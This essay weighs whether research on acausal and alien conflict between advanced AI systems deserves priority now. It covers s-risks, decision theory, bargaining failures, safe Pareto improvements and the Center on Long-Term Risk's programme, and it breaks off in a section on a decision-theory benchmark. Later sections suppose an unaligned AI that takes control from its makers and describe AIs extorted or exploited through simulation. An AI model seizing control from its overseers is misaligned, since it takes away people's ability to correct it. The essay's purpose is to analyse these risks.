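# Whether Research on Acausal and Extraterrestrial Conflict Deserves Priority Now

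## What acausal and extraterrestrial conflict would be

Extraterrestrial conflict is conflict between a civilisation that began on Earth and one that began elsewhere. Acausal conflict would arise between agents who can never communicate or physically affect each other but still take account of each other's choices, because each can predict the other or because they make decisions in similar ways. Nobody has observed either kind of conflict, but a small number of researchers study both, along with conflict between AI systems on Earth. They expect advanced AI systems to do the bargaining in each case, and they fear that a failed bargain between very powerful agents could cause unprecedented suffering.

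The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the main research organisation working on this. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports research on malicious "personas" in language models, on acausal safety, and on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Acausal safety aims to keep AI systems from being exploited or making serious mistakes in acausal interactions. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen form a separate team on that subject. People disagree about whether such work deserves time now, even when they share the fear behind it.

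### S-risks and where they come from

The fear concerns s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". They judge significance relative to all the suffering one should expect in the part of the future that life from Earth can influence. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, instead requires that the suffering exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming doesn't qualify by his standard, although farmers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020.

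How likely s-risks are depends on how they are defined. In *‘S-risks’*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will hold some suffering, possibly far more than Earth has seen. But people who speak of s-risks often mean only outcomes worse than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours guesses that these are much less likely than extinction.

A civilisation that settled other star systems could contain far more beings than Earth does, and many of them might be digital minds running on computers. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer, but some theories of consciousness allow it.

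Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing some goal: the most efficient way to reach it causes a great deal of suffering, and those in charge are indifferent or unwilling to accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, and a future version might involve sentient programs put to work or used in experiments. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or as a tactic in a conflict. A natural s-risk arises without any powerful agent, for example if wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators on a great many planets. If humans had brought the wildlife there, the suffering would count as incidental. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying because there is no evidence so far that life is common in the universe.

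Conflict belongs mainly under the agential heading, but unlike sadism, it can cause suffering even if nobody involved wants it. DiGiovanni points out that AI systems with different goals might create something terrible as a tactic, because a rival cares about preventing it. Both sides would regret the outcome and would have done better to settle. The same is true of human wars, and political scientists have explained how rational parties can end up in them anyway. Each side may gamble because it lacks information about the other, or the two may insist on incompatible ideas of a fair division. If superhuman AI systems behave roughly as game theory describes, those explanations should apply to them too.

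Conflict could also produce incidental suffering. A civilisation worried about its neighbours might simulate the evolution of other intelligent species to predict how they would behave, and a detailed enough simulation might contain generations of creatures that suffer. Baumann presents all such scenarios as informed guesses and warns that people may have thought of only a small fraction of the possibilities.

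### Three settings for conflict

What the parties can do to each other, and what they can learn about each other, depends heavily on where they are.

AI systems on Earth could communicate, inspect one another to some degree, and make credible commitments, meaning binding promises or threats that others can verify. They could also carry out their threats. One danger DiGiovanni lists is that rival laboratories, training their systems independently, might give them incompatible bargaining standards or leave them too opaque to trust one another.

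Conflict with an alien civilisation would require that aliens exist, that at least one side expands through space, and that the two come within reach of each other. It would be a familiar kind of physical conflict, over territory and resources, between parties with no shared history. DiGiovanni mentions hostile encounters between space-settling civilisations as a possible source of s-risks. In his accounting, human expansion might also prevent suffering without any fighting, if humans settle regions that would otherwise go to aliens who care less about suffering than humans do.

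Physics limits how far any such meeting can reach. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil explain in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* that the universe is expanding, and distant regions recede so fast that a ship leaving Earth now at the speed of light would never reach most of them. Baumann says that suffering in an unreachable region is lamentable but not worth any effort. He adds in a footnote that, on some theories of rational choice, people here may still affect such regions if decisions in the two places are correlated, and the acausal setting depends entirely on this possibility.

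### The dilemma of the two copies

The standard explanation uses a prisoner's dilemma, a type of game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first and its opponent's second.

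| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what a deterministic AI program that cares only about its own winnings should do when its opponent is an exact copy. Someone has duplicated the program, moved the duplicate so far away that no signal could arrive before both have chosen, and given the two programs identical inputs.

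Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The program cannot affect its copy, so under CDT it assigns the same probability *p* to the copy's cooperating whichever option it considers. Cooperating is worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for any *p*, so the program defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

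Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Under EDT, the probability the program assigns to its copy cooperating depends on its own choice. Cooperating would be conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it is worth 3, while defecting would be conclusive evidence that the copy defects, so it is worth 1. The program therefore cooperates, and each copy gets 3.

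Defenders of CDT know that cooperators do better in this game. They reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, that cooperating is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause one. The program cannot control its copy's choice, and whichever choice the copy makes, the program does better by defecting. Carlsmith finds this hard to accept for exact copies. If one program writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the other writes the same sentence, and neither can make the two differ. The outcomes worth 5 and 0 will therefore never occur, and an argument that relies on them seems to him to misdescribe the situation.

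The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. CDT favours taking both boxes and EDT favours taking only the closed one. In the late 1970s, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis noticed that a dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31 per cent would take both boxes, 21 per cent would take one, and the rest gave some other answer.

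Exact copies are a special case. Suppose instead that two players make the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Under EDT, the expected payoff is 3*q* for cooperating and 5 − 4*q* for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to one's own, EDT recommends defecting as well.

Nguyen and colleagues extend the argument to less similar agents. A copy that differs only in the colour of its shoes will almost certainly reason the same way about the dilemma. The less similar the agent, the weaker the correlation, which they call weaker acausal influence. They argue that a large enough universe would contain so many partly similar agents that even slight correlations could add up. This is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that one should cooperate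 with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence about theirs.

### From trade to threat

Agents this far apart can offer each other something only if each cares about what happens in the other's region. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes an example from the mathematician Andrew Critch, in which one civilisation values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips, the second gives some animals happy lives, and both gain by their own standards though nothing passes between them. But a civilisation that can gain from what others do in their own regions can also lose from it, which makes threats possible.

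The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If she presses it, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. Both are better off if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, so in terms of payoffs alone they are dividing a gain, as a buyer and seller do. But a trade leaves both parties better off than if neither had approached the other, whereas Bob ends up $1,000 worse off.

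Whether a threat of this kind is worth making depends on what each side can predict. Alice has nothing to gain by threatening Bob if she foresees that he will refuse, but Bob has more reason to pay if he foresees that she will press the button. Perfect foresight on both sides could favour Bob, but it could equally favour Alice if she has bound herself to press the button and Bob foresees this. According to the essay, there is no obvious solution even for two agents who can simulate each other perfectly.

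In principle, the two sides might not need a message if each could work out the other's conduct well enough, but in practice the obstacles are large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described some of them in a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces. Carrying out a threat after the other party has already chosen uses up resources and, under CDT, achieves nothing. That objection is weaker for anyone who rejects CDT, because most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also count against it. Even so, the threatening agent would most like its target to believe the threat without having to carry it out, so the target would need very detailed knowledge of that agent before taking the threat seriously. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth had such knowledge, and the post states that acausal extortion does not work on humans.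 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively on decision theory, agreed in a comment that it probably does not, but he worried that after people build advanced AI, the systems on both sides might be capable of it.

### What it means to call this a priority

People who ask whether a problem deserves priority usually consider how large it is, how much additional work would help, and how few people are already working on it. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by these factors, which it calls scale, solvability (others say tractability) and neglectedness. They have to be considered together, because an enormous problem that no one can affect is a poor use of a career, and so is an easy one that others are about to solve.

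The scale of an s-risk is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability. DiGiovanni grants that the worst cases seem much less likely than human extinction. How much that counts against working on them depends partly on one's ethics. Under suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, a small chance of astronomical suffering may outweigh nearly everything else. Someone who expects a long, happy future and gives great weight to that happiness may reasonably be more concerned with preventing extinction.

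Tractability is harder to judge. DiGiovanni requires that an intervention change something not yet settled and that the change last. Researchers cannot test either condition over centuries, and Baumann names the lack of clear feedback as one of the field's basic difficulties.

There is less doubt that the field is neglected. 80,000 Hours believes that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and CLR was looking for just $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. In a field this small, the best projects may not have been started yet. But the field may also be small because there is little useful work to do. DiGiovanni notes that a risk can look more neglected than it is when people with other aims are already reducing it without using its name.

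Most people equipped to study bargaining between AI systems could also work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. For research on acausal threats to deserve priority, an hour spent on it has to be worth more than an hour spent on alignment. It also has to be worth doing now, because even valuable research might be best left to later people or AI systems who will be better able to do it.

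CLR's researchers hold that preventing the worst suffering comes first and that conflict involving AI could plausibly cause it. The acausal safety team holds that how early AI systems reason about distant agents could have lasting consequences, including for people whose ethics do not focus on suffering. Their critics would put alignment first or defer the subject to more capable minds. Some doubt that the acausal premises are firm enough to act on or that there are any extraterrestrials to fight, and some fear that the research would make the conflicts it is meant to prevent more likely.

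## The suffering-focused case for studying AI conflict now

In the preface to its 2020 research agenda, posted in December 2019, CLR ranks s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. It is most worried about strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI assistance, and says these "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Threats have endangered civilisation before, notably during the Cold War, and CLR expects the potential harm to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

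### From a threat to suffering

If an AI system acts for people who care about the welfare of others, the most effective threat against it may be to create beings that suffer. Not every threat involves suffering, since a system that wanted only paperclips would face threats to destroy paperclips.

A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found this part of the argument persuasive. In a comment on the preface, the reviewer wrote that an AI system with no moral concern would have little reason to make humans suffer when it could do without them, so conflict and executed threats looked like the most plausible route to an s-risk. Another commenter objected that vast suffering could arise without any conflict. If a civilisation spanning many galaxies spent 0.01 per cent of its resources on nature simulations or very realistic video games whose inhabitants suffered,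 their suffering could far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The reviewer then limited the claim to the worst s-risks, in which agents deliberately cause suffering on a large scale.

The preface gives no probability for such threats, so readers cannot check the judgement that they are among the largest sources of expected suffering. That judgement also depends on very capable agents sometimes failing to reach a deal that both would prefer, because the threatened suffering never happens if the target gives in.

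### Why rational agents fight

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers that premise for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human capabilities or better. One part of this series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists the ways rational agents can reach an outcome even though they would all have preferred a different one. Jesse Clifton, CLR's executive director until January 2025, based the list on political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why states go to war. Clifton believes the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

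Private information is one cause of conflict. Suppose A and B contest a resource worth 100 units, and a war would destroy half of it and leave the rest to the winner. Only B knows whether it is strong, with an even chance of winning, or weak, with one chance in ten. A strong B expects 25 units from war and a weak B expects 5, and B will accept any offer slightly better than fighting. If A offers about 25, B accepts either way and A keeps about 75. If A offers about 5, only a weak B accepts.

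Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak. The low offer is then worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25 = 81 to A, which is more than 75, so A makes it, knowing there is a one in five chance of war.

A strong B could prevent the war by proving its strength. Economists have shown that the possibility of proof sometimes leads everyone to disclose, because others take silence as a sign of weakness. But the proof might also reveal a vulnerability that A could exploit, which would give B a reason to withhold it. Clifton suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a bargain.

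Agents may also fight because they cannot make credible promises. If country B is about to become much stronger than country A, A may attack while it still can. B would promise not to use its future strength, or to compensate A, but A has no reason to believe the promise. A similar problem arises when two countries want the same holy site and neither will share it. They could draw lots, but the loser can still go to war unless something binds it to accept the result.

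Agents who have full information and can make binding promises may still fail to coordinate. Each may commit to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing the other side if it refuses them. If each chooses its commitments without knowing the other's, the commitments can be incompatible.

Scholars outside CLR use the same theory. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between humans and AGI and finds failures of information and commitment especially likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the balance of power could shift quickly.

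Conflict between two AI systems might be easier to avoid, since they could inspect copies of each other or jointly build a successor bound to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough. A system whose rivals are gaining on it might not have time to build a more transparent successor. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors or examine an opponent's workings. There may also be permanent limits on how much a very complex agent can prove about itself.

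Clifton warns that better commitment technology could increase the total losses from conflict, because agents may make threats more often if those threats become somewhat more credible. He also considers agents with little aversion to conflict, such as a spiteful agent that values harm to its opponent. He thinks pure spite is unlikely, but even a little spite leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. For this reason, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed testing language models for spite, vengefulness and a taste for risk.

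### Two demands for 60 per cent

CLR's current work on bargaining is largely about incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before seeing that the other has done the same, and the two demands add up to 120 per cent.

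DiGiovanni gives no payoffs, but we can take them from the war described above. Suppose the resource is worth 100 units and war destroys half of it, with each side equally likely to win what remains. Each AI's expected payoff from war is then half of 50 units, or 25. An even split would give it 50, and even giving in to the other's demand would give it 40.

Suppose also that a flexible AI gives in to a locked-in demand, and that two flexible AIs split the resource evenly. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

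| | B locks in 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 25, 25 | 60, 40 |
| **A stays flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Suppose A thinks B will lock in with probability *p*. If A locks in, it expects 25*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 35*p*. If it stays flexible, it expects 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 10*p*. Locking in is better whenever *p* is below 0.4. So if each AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will lock in, both will lock in and fight. Each can then expect 25 units, when both could have had 50 by staying flexible, even though neither made an error of reasoning.

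The obvious remedy is for an AI to commit conditionally, demanding 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni explains why the AIs might not do this. If B can see that A will back down, B does better by locking in a demand for 60 per cent than by accepting an even split. A can foresee this and may decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

The AIs could also escape this problem by noticing that they are reasoning alike. If A treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of B's, as the two copies do in the prisoner's dilemma, locking in is worth 25 and staying flexible is worth 50. But two AIs built by different developers might understand the situation differently even if they accept the same decision theory, and then A's choice would be much weaker evidence of B's.

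The example shows that war between rational agents is possible, but not how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how long verification takes and on what the AIs believe about each other. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, which would reduce the damage when bargaining fails. He still considers the work worthwhile because SPI use is not overwhelmingly likely and the conflicts could be enormous.

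The losses in the table are also only wasted resources, not suffering. The same bargaining failure becomes an s-risk if one side has committed to creating suffering instead of going to war, as the AIs in the example would have. CLR's argument therefore requires both a failed bargain and a threat to create suffering.

### How much depends on the ethics

According to CLR's *Research* page, most suffering-focused views also give weight to things other than suffering. A 2018 essay listed there distinguishes two quantities that matter for anyone trying to improve the long-term future. One is how much good it takes to outweigh a given amount of bad, which is a moral judgement. The other is how much bad to expect in the future for each unit of good, which is a factual estimate.

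Suppose that a future in which humanity survives would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and that one unit of suffering counts as much as *w* units of happiness. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a thousand is worth 1 − 0.05*w*. Suppose also that a conflict would cause 10,000 units of suffering. A second project that lowers the probability of that conflict by one in 100,000 is worth 0.1*w*.

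If happiness and suffering count equally, the extinction project is worth 0.95 and the conflict project 0.1. The two are equal when *w*, the weight on suffering, is about 6.7. At 10, the conflict project is worth twice as much. At 20, preventing extinction has no net value, because the suffering in the surviving future cancels out its happiness. Giving more weight to suffering thus increases the value of preventing the conflict and reduces the value of preventing extinction.

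All these numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If research on conflict reduced the risk by only one in ten million, *w* would have to be almost 20 for the research to come out ahead. A high *w* also doesn't favour work on conflict over other ways of preventing suffering, such as winning protection for digital minds. The case for choosing conflict still depends on CLR's factual claims that conflict is one of the largest sources of expected suffering and that research can do something about it.

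Much of the argument does not depend on suffering-focused ethics. Rational agents can fail to reach a deal, and almost anyone would regret a war that left both sides with half of what they could have had. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* describes more cooperative AI as valuable for everybody who wants to shape the long-run future. The agenda's preface says its research questions should be useful on a range of ethical views.

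There is more disagreement about whether they deserve priority. The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer thought the agenda made sense for someone who believes that s-risks far outweigh extinction. On other views, the reviewer expected other technical safety research to do more good, because an AI system that is merely indifferent to humans seemed more likely and easier to address. A commenter replied that many alignment proposals rely on human overseers, so it would be useful to know when people will believe an AI's commitments. The reviewer still wouldn't recommend the agenda for that reason, but thought some of it might matter for strategy.

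### One theory for three settings

CLR's advocates hope that the same research will be useful well beyond AI systems on Earth. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* defines bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Its examples range from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AGI projects and negotiations over norms for settling space. The agents in the model need not maximise expected utility or follow any particular decision theory. Bargaining could fail anywhere because of incompatible demands, so a way of limiting the damage might also be useful anywhere. CLR said in its 2025 annual review that it was interested in SPIs for both acausal safety and AI conflict in general.

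The acausal case could also make research on ordinary cooperation more valuable. CLR's *2023 Fundraiser* argued that if ECL is sound, people may have reason to promote a compromise between their own values and those of many distant agents. It would then be much more important for AI systems, even aligned ones, to cooperate well with agents with different values.

But DiGiovanni's model makes assumptions that fit some settings much better than others. Its two agents make only fully credible commitments and have no private information. Each knows which program the other has committed to before they start bargaining, and they then report their demands to each other. He acknowledges these simplifications, but expects that private information and doubtful commitments will not change which interventions look most promising.

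Two AI companies on Earth could try to arrange something like this, perhaps with a server that both trust, but it would be much harder for civilisations around different stars. Even the nearest stars are more than four light years from us, so each side would learn of the other's commitments years after they were made. That would make the delay that causes the trouble in the 60 per cent example very long. Clifton adds that it may be impossible to summarise how willing a complex civilisation is to fight. The other side might have to run computationally demanding simulations to find out, and might still be unable to verify the information it had received.

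Agents at an acausal distance cannot exchange reports or inspect one another, and there may be a vast number of them instead of two. DiGiovanni notes that an agent that commits to taking part in ECL doesn't need to make the commitment credible to anyone, because it hopes only that others will decide as it does, but this is of little use against threats. In his SPI agenda, he says that the existing results require each agent to verify precisely how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and he hopes to find out whether some SPIs can work without this verification. If they cannot, a remedy designed for AI systems on Earth may not work for agents that can never examine one another.

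The Effective Altruism Foundation acknowledged a related difficulty in *Foundations of rational agency*, the part of the 2020 agenda on acausal reasoning. Agents may need simulations to learn about distant counterparts, but there are fundamental limits on what they can learn this way. The foundation still thought the stakes were high enough to justify further study. For now, the explanation of why bargains fail seems to apply more widely than the proposed remedies.

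### CLR's programme since 2020

According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers founded the organization in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until its operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

The 2020 agenda covered AI strategy and governance, credible commitment, peaceful bargaining, experiments with existing AI systems, human oversight and the foundations of rational choice. A companion page, CLR's *Priority areas* (2020), listed research on interactions between AI systems first. It included ECL under decision theory and mentioned extraterrestrials only as an example of the "seemingly esoteric" topics CLR was willing to consider. Because of a funding shortfall, CLR adopted a significantly smaller budget in 2023 than in 2022.

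By 2024 CLR was turning towards experiments on language models, and Taylor's proposal to measure spite and similar traits was part of that change. She acknowledged that nobody could say whether results from current models would apply to much more advanced systems, and she put more hope in the skills researchers would gain from the work.

Clifton stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director. In February, Taylor and Cook (2025) announced in *2025 Plans* that most of CLR's research would be experimental work on language models. They wanted CLR to build expertise and a reputation that would help it work with AI companies and the wider safety community. Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke led the experimental research, which by then concerned malicious personas in language models.

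CLR sought $400,000 for 2026 to pay for this expansion and help keep twelve months of spending in reserve. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* lists one to three new experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing power. The conceptual researcher would study when interventions against s-risks are robust enough to attempt. None of the planned research posts was specifically for SPIs.

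The SPI work nevertheless became better defined in 2026. In February, CLR held a workshop on how AI companies could make the use of SPIs more likely. Outside participants advised CLR to clarify the concepts further and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and DiGiovanni's April agenda followed that advice. It proposes testing current models, doing theoretical work alongside a pitch to AI companies, and preparing to hand some of the research over to AI.

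CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that "very limited capacity" was the bottleneck for this work, and CLR announced a four-week online course for August to find recruits. Six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader questions about s-risks. This supports CLR's claim that few people study the subject, but it also means that most of the fellows were not working on the bargaining problem at the centre of CLR's argument.

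*CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, November 2026) keeps the same basic strategy. DiGiovanni wants the AI systems that CLR can influence to use SPIs, and the agents they bargain with to be willing to take part. Because these systems will probably be better placed than humans to put SPIs into practice, he concentrates on early decisions that could prevent them from doing so. CLR plans to keep asking experts for feedback and says its priorities may change.

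Very little of this research is explicitly about acausal or alien conflict. CLR's research page lists 140 outputs since 2009. At least five of those from 2016 onwards are about ECL: three from 2017, one from 2023 and one from 2024. The 2024 output argues that humans and early AI systems should doubt whether ECL gives them any practical guidance. One report, from 2022, models how common alien civilisations are. CLR's summaries of its 23 outputs from 2025 and 2026 mention neither subject.

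The public list leaves out some internal work. During 2025, CLR summarized parts of an unpublished "overseer's manual" for its collaborators in acausal safety. The manual is meant to help people prevent AI systems from making serious mistakes in acausal trade. The summaries include a post on how AI systems might need to be wiser before they attempt such trades.

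## The case for acausal safety research now

*Acausal research and interventions*, a funding proposal by Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen, argues that people should start influencing how AI systems handle acausal interactions before those systems become much more capable. The proposal appears on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. It has no date, but its first funders commented on it in about June 2025, and the team describes its December 2024 benchmark as recent.

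The team has close ties to CLR. Nguyen once managed CLR's summer research fellowship, Oesterheld and Cooper were mentors there, and the proposal credits Oesterheld with inventing both ECL and SPIs. But while CLR worries most that failed bargains will lead to extreme suffering, the team's argument starts from everything humanity could gain or lose. It considers two cases, one where people succeed in aligning AI and one where they fail.

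### What an aligned AI could gain or lose

An AI that shares its designers' goals could still deal badly with distant agents. The team argues that handling acausal interactions poorly could lead humanity to lose all its resources, while handling them well could multiply the value humanity creates.

The gain would come from trade. Suppose humanity and a distant civilisation each have 100 units of resources and get one unit of value from every unit they spend at home. Each also cares about something in the other's region, and gets three units of value from every unit the other spends on it. If both spend 10 units on what the other wants, each ends up with 90 + 30 = 120 units of value instead of 100.

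That gain of a fifth is far short of multiplying humanity's value. For trade to do that, distant civilisations would have to provide things that humans value far more than anything the same resources could produce here. If each unit were worth 30 instead of three, each side would end up with 390. This is conceivable, since a civilisation could perhaps give up some practice that horrifies humans and lose almost nothing by it. But it depends on what distant civilisations are like, and the team offers no estimate.

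### Exploiting a causal decision theorist

The team mainly worries that AI systems will follow causal decision theory, or be incompetent at decision theory, and so be open to exploitation through "acausal money pumps". A money pump is a set of deals that each look good to an agent but together leave it poorer. An AI with exactly the values its designers intended could lose its resources this way, and the team says it might then be "effectively unaligned".

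The proposal contains no worked example, but Oesterheld had already written about such deals in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). In one such deal, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted the customer's choice and put $3 in each box she expects the customer not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

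At least one box always contains $3, because the seller never expects the customer to buy both. A customer who follows CDT must therefore think that one of the boxes has at least an even chance of containing the money. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the customer pays $1 for it. But the seller usually predicts this choice, so the box contains money only one time in four, and the customer gets back 75 cents on average. Under EDT, choosing a box is evidence that it is empty, so a customer who follows EDT keeps the dollar.

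The seller can take the customer's dollar directly, which a distant agent cannot do. An AI that follows CDT would normally have no reason to give in to a demand from someone it could never affect, because giving in would change nothing in the distant region.

Simulation is one way around this obstacle. If the distant agent runs detailed copies of the AI, the AI may not know whether it is the original or a copy. A copy's choices do affect the agent running it, so an AI following CDT might comply in case it is a copy. The original would reason the same way and comply too, using real resources.

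A distant agent could exploit an AI in this way only if it knew the AI well enough to simulate it and the AI took the possibility seriously. The box example shows that a good predictor can profit from an agent that follows causal decision theory, but it is a much stronger claim that someone in an unreachable region could take everything a civilisation owns.

Abandoning CDT might not make an AI safe either. Under EDT, an AI could treat its refusal as evidence about what a distant agent will do, which could give it a reason to comply. The team acknowledges that its concerns apply to many decision theories. It is most worried about CDT, but says it wants people and AI systems to reflect carefully on decision theory before anyone settles the matter.

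The team has two further objections to CDT. The first is that it expects AI systems that follow CDT to be worse at acausal trade, so they would miss gains as well as suffer losses. The second is that it expects them to be worse at ordinary cooperation with agents they can affect, which would matter even to someone who thinks distant agents are irrelevant.

### Lost value as well as suffering

Someone who cares mainly about a long and happy future has as much reason to fear losing all of humanity's resources as to fear extinction. Suppose alignment succeeds half the time, and one aligned civilisation in a hundred then loses everything through an acausal mistake. Research that prevented a tenth of those mistakes would save one part in 2,000 of the future's expected value. That is half the benefit of lowering extinction risk by one in a thousand.

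These numbers are invented, and the one-in-a-hundred figure is especially hard to judge. Unlike the comparison between preventing extinction and preventing conflict, though, this one doesn't depend on how much weight a person gives to suffering, as long as they think the future is worth having. But the team's case requires a substantial chance of the mistake.

People who focus on reducing suffering have their own reasons to support the work. The team might also work to ensure that AI systems use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) such as surrogate goals, which are given to an agent so that threats target them instead of what its designers care about. The team believes this would drastically improve the worst outcomes of conflict between AI systems.

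The essay *Implications of ECL* gives the two camps another reason to help each other. If someone focused on creating good futures helps someone focused on preventing bad ones, that is some evidence that distant people in the second camp are helping those in the first. The author guesses that one's choices are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share one's own. If so, each camp should care at least 10 per cent as much about the other's values as about its own. This argument only works for people who already accept ECL and its acausal premises.

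### What an unaligned AI would need

The team argues that the work could do good even if alignment fails and an AI takes control in pursuit of goals that no human wanted. An AI that cooperated acausally could benefit distant civilisations, some of which might partly share human values, while one that did not could harm them.

An AI that has taken control from its makers could have a selfish reason to treat distant civilisations better than it treats the people who built it. It can take whatever its makers have, so it doesn't need their cooperation. Distant civilisations have resources that it can never reach, and they might use some of them for its purposes in return for its help.

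For this to happen, the AI would have to care about what goes on in places it cannot affect. *Implications of ECL* calls values "universe-wide" if an agent who held them, and could have a large enough impact outside the reachable region, would base every choice mainly on that impact. An AI that wanted to maximize paperclips everywhere would have such values, but one that wanted only to keep its own reward signal high would not, so distant agents would have nothing to offer it.

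The AI would also have to treat its own choices as connected to those of distant agents, and the team hopes to influence whether it does. Cooperation would take ability as well as willingness. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines how language models behave when they cannot communicate. A commenter replied that successful acausal cooperation between different models also depends on other abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. An AI would need some idea of which agents exist, what they want and how they decide. An AI powerful enough to take over the world might well be able to work these things out, so this condition seems less demanding than the others.

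The benefits would also have to reach someone humans care about. The agents most like an unaligned AI may be other unaligned AIs. If an unaligned AI traded only with them, it might make staples for one that made paperclips in return, without furthering any human values. The team's case therefore requires some trade with civilisations that partly share human values. The team suggests encouraging what it calls "porous values" in AI systems, which would make such trades more likely and more valuable if alignment failed.

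*Implications of ECL* raises the possibility that a misaligned AI would spare humanity, perhaps leaving it a solar system to live in. This would require some distant agent to value the survival of young civilisations more than anything else the AI could do for it with the same resources. The author calls attempts to influence misaligned AI for the sake of cooperation "very gnarly", because it is hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm.

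The most awkward condition is that developers whose training had failed to give an AI the goals they intended would still have to succeed in giving it the approach to decisions they intended. This is possible because an AI could acquire habits of reasoning from its training data even if its goals went wrong. But a very capable AI might revise those habits, or might have learned to cooperate without anyone's help. The team answers that an AI that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) may choose to keep it, however intelligent it becomes.

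The case for helping distant civilisations through an unaligned AI is weaker than the case for protecting an aligned AI, because it requires all of these conditions to hold. Such work does have an unusual merit, which is that it could still do some good in a future where alignment has failed. Even so, *Implications of ECL* does not find that caring about the values of distant misaligned AIs significantly reduces the value of alignment work.

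### Measurement, training data and advice

The team planned to start by studying how language models reason about decision theory. Its benchmark, DTBench, uses multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's choice is evidence of how similar agents, such as its copies, behave. According to Epoch AI, an AI research group, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40 per cent. Another 130 questions cover attitudes, such as whether the model would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

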